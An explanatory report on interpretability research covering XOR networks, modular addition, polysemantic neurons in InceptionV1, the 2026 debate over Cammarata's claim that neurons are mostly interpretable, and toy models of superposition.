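# Polysemantic neurons, grokking and the decoding of small neural networks

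## What a small network computes and what it means to decode one

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write the arithmetic that combines the weights with an input, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Anyone who has the finished network can look up every weight, but the list does not show what method the network uses to reach its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to recover that method, and they often call this reverse-engineering or decoding the network.

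Two phenomena have shaped much of this work. A polysemantic neuron is a unit inside a network that responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so no single label fits it. Grokking occurs when a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. This report first covers polysemantic neurons, in an image classifier and then in toy networks built to study them. It then covers grokking, including the decoding of a network that had grokked addition and the experiments on why the success comes so late. Next, it discusses networks that add by other methods, networks that compose permutations, and a network of only 432 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) that researchers have not managed to decode. It ends with how much of this applies to large language models.

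### Neurons, layers and logits

A neuron in this sense is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one more adjustable number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

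activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A single neuron can compute only a limited range of functions. For example, it cannot add two numbers a and b, each 0 or 1, and keep only the remainder after division by 2, so that 1 + 1 gives 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that this function, also called "exclusive or" or XOR, is beyond a single neuron with a yes-or-no output. The neuron's output depends on a weighted sum of a and b, and raising b from 0 to 1 changes that sum by the same amount whatever a is. But XOR requires that change to switch the output from 0 to 1 when a is 0, and from 1 to 0 when a is 1.

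Two neurons between the input and the output are enough to get round this. The textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2024), *Neural Networks*, gives a set of weights that works, adapted from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Both neurons receive a and b with weight 1, and they differ only in their biases, which are 0 and −1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂. For the input 1, 1 the two totals are 2 and 1, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. For the input 0, 0 the totals are 0 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is again 0. The neurons h₁ and h₂ form a hidden layer, so called because its values are neither the input nor the output.

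Most of the networks discussed below choose among several possible answers. Such a network has one output for each answer. The score at that output is the answer's logit, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. We can adapt the textbook network to work this way by using h₁ − 2h₂ as the logit for the answer 1 and 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ as the logit for the answer 0. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and it goes as follows for each of the four inputs.

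| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

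### Training, weight decay and memorising

Jurafsky and Martin give the weights in their example, but in practice weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual loss for a choice among answers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. It is zero when the network gives every right answer a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. At each step, the training algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

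A network's loss can fall while its accuracy stays the same. The little network above gets all four answers right, but it gives each right answer a probability of only 0.73, so its loss is about 0.31. Multiplying the weights and bias of its output layer by ten leaves its answers unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.00005. Training that minimizes only the loss will therefore keep enlarging the weights after every answer is correct.

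Weight decay works against this by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step or, in another common version, by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. The weight norm, a standard measure of the weights' overall size, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Leaving biases aside, the small network has four input weights of 1 and output weights of 1, −2, −1 and 2. Their squares add up to 14, so the norm is about 3.7, compared with about 31.7 for the enlarged version. Under weight decay, a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it up, so training tends towards solutions that fit the examples with small weights.

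A network can reach a low loss on its training examples without finding a general rule, so researchers hold some examples back as a test set. The algorithm adjusts the weights using only the training set, and researchers use the test set only to check the result. A network has generalised if it does well on both sets, and has memorised, or overfitted, if it does well on the training set but badly on the test set.

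The difference between memorising and generalising can also show in the weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 0s and 1s to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on digits all along the string, because accidental patterns in the irrelevant digits help to tell one training string from another. Once it had generalised, the weights on those 27 digits were close to zero. Weight decay favours the general rule here because it needs fewer large weights than the memorised answers do.

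### Addition with a remainder

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime p. The complete table for p = 5 is small enough to print.

| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | (4) |
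| a = 1 | 1 | (2) | 3 | 4 | (0) |
| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | (0) | 1 |
| a = 3 | (3) | 4 | 0 | (1) | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | (1) | 2 | (3) |

Suppose the 17 entries without parentheses form the training set and the eight in parentheses form the test set. A network could memorize the 17 as separate facts, but these would not determine the other eight, and guessing would get about one in five of them right. A network that has learned the rule fills in all 25. Because one rule generates the whole table, the training entries contain enough information to work out the test entries.

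Real experiments use larger primes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. They trained a network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. A random guess is right less than 1% of the time, so a high test score is unlikely to be luck. Because there are only 12,769 possible inputs, the researchers can check the network's answer to every one, and the only open question is how it computes those answers.

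The task is harder for a network than it looks to someone who can already count. The number 3 reaches the network as a list of p entries, with a 1 in the place for 3 and zeros everywhere else, a format known as one-hot encoding. In this format, the numbers are p unrelated labels, with no indication that 3 comes after 2, so the network has to learn any structure it uses during training.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a network on this task, with p = 67 and a single hidden layer of 24 ReLU neurons. Each of the 67 numbers has its own list of 24 weights, one for each neuron. The network looks up the lists for a and b, adds them entry by entry and replaces negative entries with zero. It then computes 67 logits, each a weighted sum of the 24 resulting activations. The network has 67 × 24 input weights and the same number of output weights, 3,216 in total. It does the same kinds of calculation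 as the two-neuron example on a larger scale, but nobody could work out its method just by reading through the weights.

### What a transformer adds

Some of the networks below are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, for modular addition, the two numbers and an equals sign. It first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Attention then carries information between positions in the sequence, in proportions that depend on what the positions contain. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which has a hidden layer of neurons like those above, works on each position separately. Attention and the MLP layer each add their results to a running total at each position, and a last set of weights turns the total into logits. The network that Nanda and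 colleagues studied gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

### Features, circuits and ablation

The activations of a layer, written as a list, mark a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in that space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on an image classifier, supplied much of the field's vocabulary and proposed that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron.

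The two-neuron network has examples of both. Neuron h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, so it represents that property by itself. Neither neuron represents "exactly one input is 1", but the direction (1, −2) does, because h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss this feature, which determines the network's answer.

Researchers have not settled whether every feature is a direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure among the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. They cite representations that a single direction does not capture, and treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that works in some settings.

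A circuit is a set of neurons or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit is the whole network in the two-neuron case, but in a large network it may be a tiny part, and it is hard to show that this part carries out the computation. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a part, or overwriting its activation with another value, and checking whether the network's answers change and how.

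Setting h₂ to zero in the two-neuron network changes only the answer for 1, 1, from 0 to 1. The network then computes "a or b", which suggests that h₂ corrects the case in which both inputs are 1. The result depends on the replacement value. If h₂ is instead fixed at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, the answer for 1, 1 is still wrong, and the two logits also tie for 0, 1 and for 1, 0. An experimenter who tried only the average might conclude that h₂ contributes to three of the four answers.

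Barez and colleagues distinguish between showing that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour and showing that it is sufficient. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries activations from a different input. They report that circuits in practice rarely pass both tests while being small, and that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

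Decoding a network means working out from its weights and activations which algorithm it runs. The two-neuron network counts the ones in its input and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. This description is much shorter than a list of weights and activations, and it can be used to predict what the network will do. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable for this reason, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They also describe a more demanding test, in which researchers set the weights by hand from the explanation alone and compare the copy with the original. Nanda and colleagues ran a related test, replacing parts of a trained network with the formulas they believed those parts computed and measuring whether its performance suffered.

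## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Both neurons in the two-neuron network can be described in a few words, but many neurons in larger networks are hard to describe this briefly. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah and colleagues reported that one of its neurons, number 55 in a layer called 4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated features polysemantic, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature.

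The word "apparently" matters in this definition because people judge whether two inputs are related. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some property that excites the neuron, and rejected the idea. They thought the neuron responds separately to cat eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. Nick Cammarata, one of the colleagues, changed his mind about this six years later.

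### How researchers find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to see what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. InceptionV1 applies a neuron's weights at every position in an image, so researchers can also crop out the patch that activates it most. For neuron 4e:55, the top images include some of cats and others of cars.

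A photograph of a car usually includes a road, and the grid alone cannot show which of the two excites the neuron. Feature visualisation helps to separate them. A program starts with an image of random noise and calculates, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. It then changes every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats both steps many times. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The result is an artificial picture that contains whatever excites the neuron. To find out whether a neuron has several triggers, researchers can produce a batch of these pictures at once and penalise similarity between them.

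Both methods concentrate on the neuron's strongest responses. A neuron that responds strongly to cats may also respond weakly to many other things, which the top examples won't show. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a study of the same classifier's early layers, therefore shows example images at several levels of activation. Both methods also produce only pictures, so somebody still has to work out what the pictures have in common. Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues went wrong at this step.

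### Why such neurons stand in the way of decoding

If one neuron detects wheels, another detects cars, and the weight from the first to the second is large and positive, the weight is easy to interpret. The network counts a wheel as evidence for a car. But if the first neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the same weight could mean that the network counts cat faces as evidence for a car, or car fronts, or both. Olah and colleagues pointed out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

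How common these neurons are therefore matters a lot. *Curve Detectors*, a related essay on InceptionV1, argued that if every neuron were meaningful and their connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse-engineering whole networks, but it conceded that not every neuron is meaningful.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (covered in the next section). If that is right, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers need to recover the underlying features first. They usually do so with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used lists with two to eight times as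 many directions as the layer had neurons. The drawback is that researchers then study only an approximation of the network.

### The V shape

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour may be unnecessary. He previously worked on interpretability at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, a start-up in the same field. His 26,000-word essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, starts from the evidence that he and his co-authors once used to argue the opposite.

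In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes opening the grid of cats and cars, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asking for the first time what one thing they might all show. He writes that the answer was obvious almost at once: "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron." A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

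An explanation based on a set of pictures will naturally fit those pictures, so the useful evidence comes from other images. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's muzzle and a snail's shell leave the neuron inactive.

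The pool table and the dobermann are the most informative of these examples. The neuron responds to a pool table, which the cat-and-car description would not predict. It does not respond to a dobermann's face, even though, except in outline, that face is much more like a cat's than a pool table is. The V shape therefore accounts for cases that the old description gets wrong.

These are still selected examples, so they don't show how much of the neuron's behaviour the V shape explains. One could measure how well the sharpness of an outline predicts the activation over thousands of random images, or compare the neuron's response to a cat's face with its response to a pool-table corner of the same angle. If the cat excited the neuron far more, the V would be only part of what the neuron detects. The cat legs on the original list also don't fit the new description as obviously as the faces do.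 Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version makes a milder claim than "not a cat and car neuron". It says that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

If the V-shape reading holds, it removes the difficulty with the weights. A later neuron could combine a V shape with fur to detect a cat, and another could combine a V shape with shiny metal to detect a car. The weight from 4e:55 would mean the same thing in both places. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. He suspects people missed them because they describe neurons by listing nouns. When he is stuck on a neuron, he now asks how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns.

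### Recursive generalisation and other causes

Some neurons respond to things that share no common shape. Cammarata proposes that many of these neurons develop through a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. In his example, from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last triggers would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but each step between them is small.

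Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote on neurons in a model trained on both images and text. He had not yet watched neurons develop during training, but he has since done so and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. As he describes them, generalisation is close to the opposite of superposition. Generalisation puts similar things together in a neuron, whereas superposition puts unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time and so seldom interfere with each other.

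He lists five possible reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic. The first is bad tools. One neuron in a language model responded to text about the Titanic and to a range of seemingly unrelated text. In many of the unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. The second reason is bad explanations of what the tools show. Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

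The third reason is bad learning, where a flawed design or poor training data leaves the network with muddled neurons. The fourth is recursive generalisation, and the fifth is superposition. Only superposition would mean that the network combines unrelated things because it has too few neurons, and Cammarata thinks superposition is rare enough to ignore. Researchers have produced polysemantic neurons in toy networks that had more neurons than they needed, so a shortage of neurons cannot be the only cause.

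Cammarata's main evidence for bad learning is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones he found broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. He did not find the more arbitrary mixtures that superposition would lead one to expect in networks with less room.

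This is good evidence that a network of that size can do the task without tangled neurons, but weaker evidence about the original network, which had a different design and has messy late layers. Cammarata also retrained the original design, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and concluded that they were spreading to neighbouring features rather than collecting features at random.

He also withdraws the first published example of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and they thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

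### Three audits

The claim that drew the most attention was about language models. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. The project scored each explanation by how well it could be used to predict the neuron's activation, word by word, on passages of text. Only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that captured more than half of the variation. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since gone back to the same model with newer AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

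The highest figure comes from Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts these two ends, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

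| Network | Units counted | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2023) | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation captures over half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (2026) | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Neuron poles | One main job | Roughly 90% |

The percentages in the last column rise from 1.7% to 90%, but as thezvi notes, they are not a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL audits at least concern the same network. The 70% comes from a sample of 500, so chance could move it by about four percentage points either way, far less than the gap between the audits. But both the criterion and the tools changed between them. In 2023 a neuron failed if GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, even if a good one existed. It also failed if the explanation was right about the strongest activations but wrong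 about most of the others. For example, a neuron might fire strongly on the Titanic and weakly on steam engines and sea voyages in general. The explanation "the Titanic" might capture 40% of the variation, in which case the neuron would fail the old test and pass the new one.

The Qwen3 figure also counts each neuron's two poles separately. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole therefore counts as two successes, although many people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles qualified and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would qualify in about 81% of neurons.

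Cammarata concedes much of this in a footnote. He writes that the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered, but those samples are small. He had removed the single score from the essay, then put it back because early readers felt lost without a number.

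### One main job

Some of the first reactions were ecstatic. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that the day of publication might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. MIT Technology Review collected several of their replies, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

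Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron shows why one might think so. Its history explains how "iy" and "do it yourself" came to share a neuron, but they are still different things in a text, and someone reading one of the neuron's outgoing weights still has to work out which of them it concerns. Cammarata answers that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. He does not think the exact cutoff matters much, and cares more about why things share a neuron.

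This disagreement is partly about words, but experiments can test whether the weak activations matter. An MLP layer adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons. If most of them are slightly active at any moment, their small contributions could have an important combined effect, which a description of each neuron's main job would miss. Testing this requires removing all the weak activations together.

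Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, which Goodfire published on 10 November with Cammarata among the authors. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so the weak activations in this model contribute little to an average prediction.

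They also tested how well descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons fire. An AI agent experimented on a neuron and wrote a description, and a second model predicted from the description alone whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which will seldom mention anything close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that any such replacement could repair. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more guarded position than the essay's title suggests.

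A result from one model may not hold for neural networks in general. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction of a large model therefore requires accounting for more neurons, even if each one is easy to interpret.

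Some support comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The researchers or an AI agent chose the neurons by their descriptions and triggers. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A companion study found that neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's running total at the same time, so a neuron with two meanings may still be unambiguous in any particular sentence.

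None of these results answers another of Nanda's objections, that an explanation of a neuron may be incomplete. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might also be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fired together with a representation of socks. A correct account of the neuron's main function would leave this out, and a test based on average loss would miss it if the combination were rare. According to HeadTopics, Nanda also argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Cammarata partly agrees. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

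## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Cammarata's claim that superposition is rare is hard to check in a large network because nobody has a list of the features the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic (the developer of Claude), avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They gave each network more features than it had dimensions and looked at what happened to the extra ones.

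A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with m. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent extra features. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, any feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, that is, zero on most inputs. Many features of text are probably very sparse. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

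### The data and the network

Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network compresses the n numbers into m hidden numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. The network uses the same directions to read the features back out. Before adding the bias and applying the ReLU, it computes its reading for feature i as the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j. The term with j = i comes from the feature itself, and the other terms are interference. The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero if the two directions are at right angles, positive if they point partly the same way, and negative if they point partly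 opposite ways.

The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU. A linear model never gains from superposition. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short proof for equally important features whose values average zero. The model reduces the loss by an amount proportional to the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which measure how much that matrix stretches space along its own axes. No term in the sum can exceed 1, and at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero, so the sum is at most m. A model that gives m features a dimension each and ignores the rest reaches this limit.

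The first experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model learned the five most important features and ignored the other fifteen. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. At first it put them in antipodal pairs, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

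Another experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The squared length of a column is about 1 if the network represents that feature and about 0 if it does not, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. As sparsity increased, the number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly. In that range the represented features formed antipodal pairs, with about 60 features in 30 dimensions.

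### Two features in one dimension

The case of two equally important features and one hidden dimension is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows why antipodal pairs work so well. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active.

The network could keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces the first feature perfectly, and its output for the second is a constant set by the bias. The best constant is the feature's average value, p/2, and the expected squared error is the feature's variance. A value drawn evenly from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/3, so:

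cost of dropping one feature = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the network could store both features as W = [1, −1] with zero bias. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8. The readings are 0.8 and −0.8, the ReLU replaces the −0.8 with zero, and both outputs are correct. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and there are two outputs:

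cost of storing both = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 from dropping a feature and 0.003 from sharing. At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is about a hundred times smaller, because it shrinks in proportion to p², while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives both losses for any distribution of values. It concludes that keeping m features and dropping the rest is never the best solution when features are independent and rarely active.

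When only one feature is active, negative interference causes no error, because the ReLU turns any negative reading of the other feature into zero, which is its true value. The ReLU does not remove positive interference. With W = [1, 1], a first feature of 0.8 would produce readings of 0.8 for both features. A negative bias can remove small amounts of positive interference, but it also lowers the readings of active features. Without the ReLU, even the antipodal pair works badly. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best linear reading of either feature from x₁ − x₂ accounts for only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

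Elhage and colleagues checked whether training produces these solutions. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, varied p from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. Depending on the combination, the networks dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored both features as a pair. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and roughly matched those predicted by comparing the losses of the three solutions.

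That calculation left out a fourth possibility, in which the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, called such features "confused" in a comment published with the paper. He worked out the exact loss for a version without biases and found that when both features are common and important, the best weights can both be close to 1/√2, which produces this averaging. If the features are equally important, averaging them gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one and using the best bias, so the threshold of 4/7 still holds for the solutions compared here. McGrath also found that the best weights for a pair can differ somewhat from [1, −1], so the true boundary is slightly off 4/7.

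### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more dimensions, the network can also arrange features in other shapes. To tell these apart, Elhage and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and any overlap, positive or negative, reduces it. Across networks trained at different levels of sparsity, the features' dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions, each of which follows from the angles of a regular shape.

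| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dot products with the other features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

In every row, the dimensionality equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The pentagon fits the most features per dimension, but it is the only shape in the table with positive dot products. A single active feature therefore produces false readings for its two neighbours, and the trained networks removed these readings with a slightly negative bias. Some features also had a dimensionality of 3/8, which corresponds to eight features in three dimensions at the corners of a square antiprism (a cube with one face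 twisted by 45 degrees).

A network with 30 dimensions divides the space into small subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different subspaces never interfere. Within each subspace, the features form a pair, a triangle or another small shape. During training, features sometimes jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

The regular shapes depend on all the features being alike. Five features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they instead made that feature rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the others as two antipodal pairs. Correlations between features also affect the arrangement. Features that tend to be active together are placed at right angles if there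 is room and side by side otherwise, whereas features that are never active together tend to be placed opposite each other.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to their model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, have since explained much of it. They trained the same model 3,200 times with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions and many levels of sparsity. The features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of hidden dimensions, so the networks left almost no space unused. They then proved that if the total is exact, the features must divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, with the directions in each group spread evenly over its subspace. If k features of equal length share d dimensions in this way, each has a dimensionality of d/k, as in the table.

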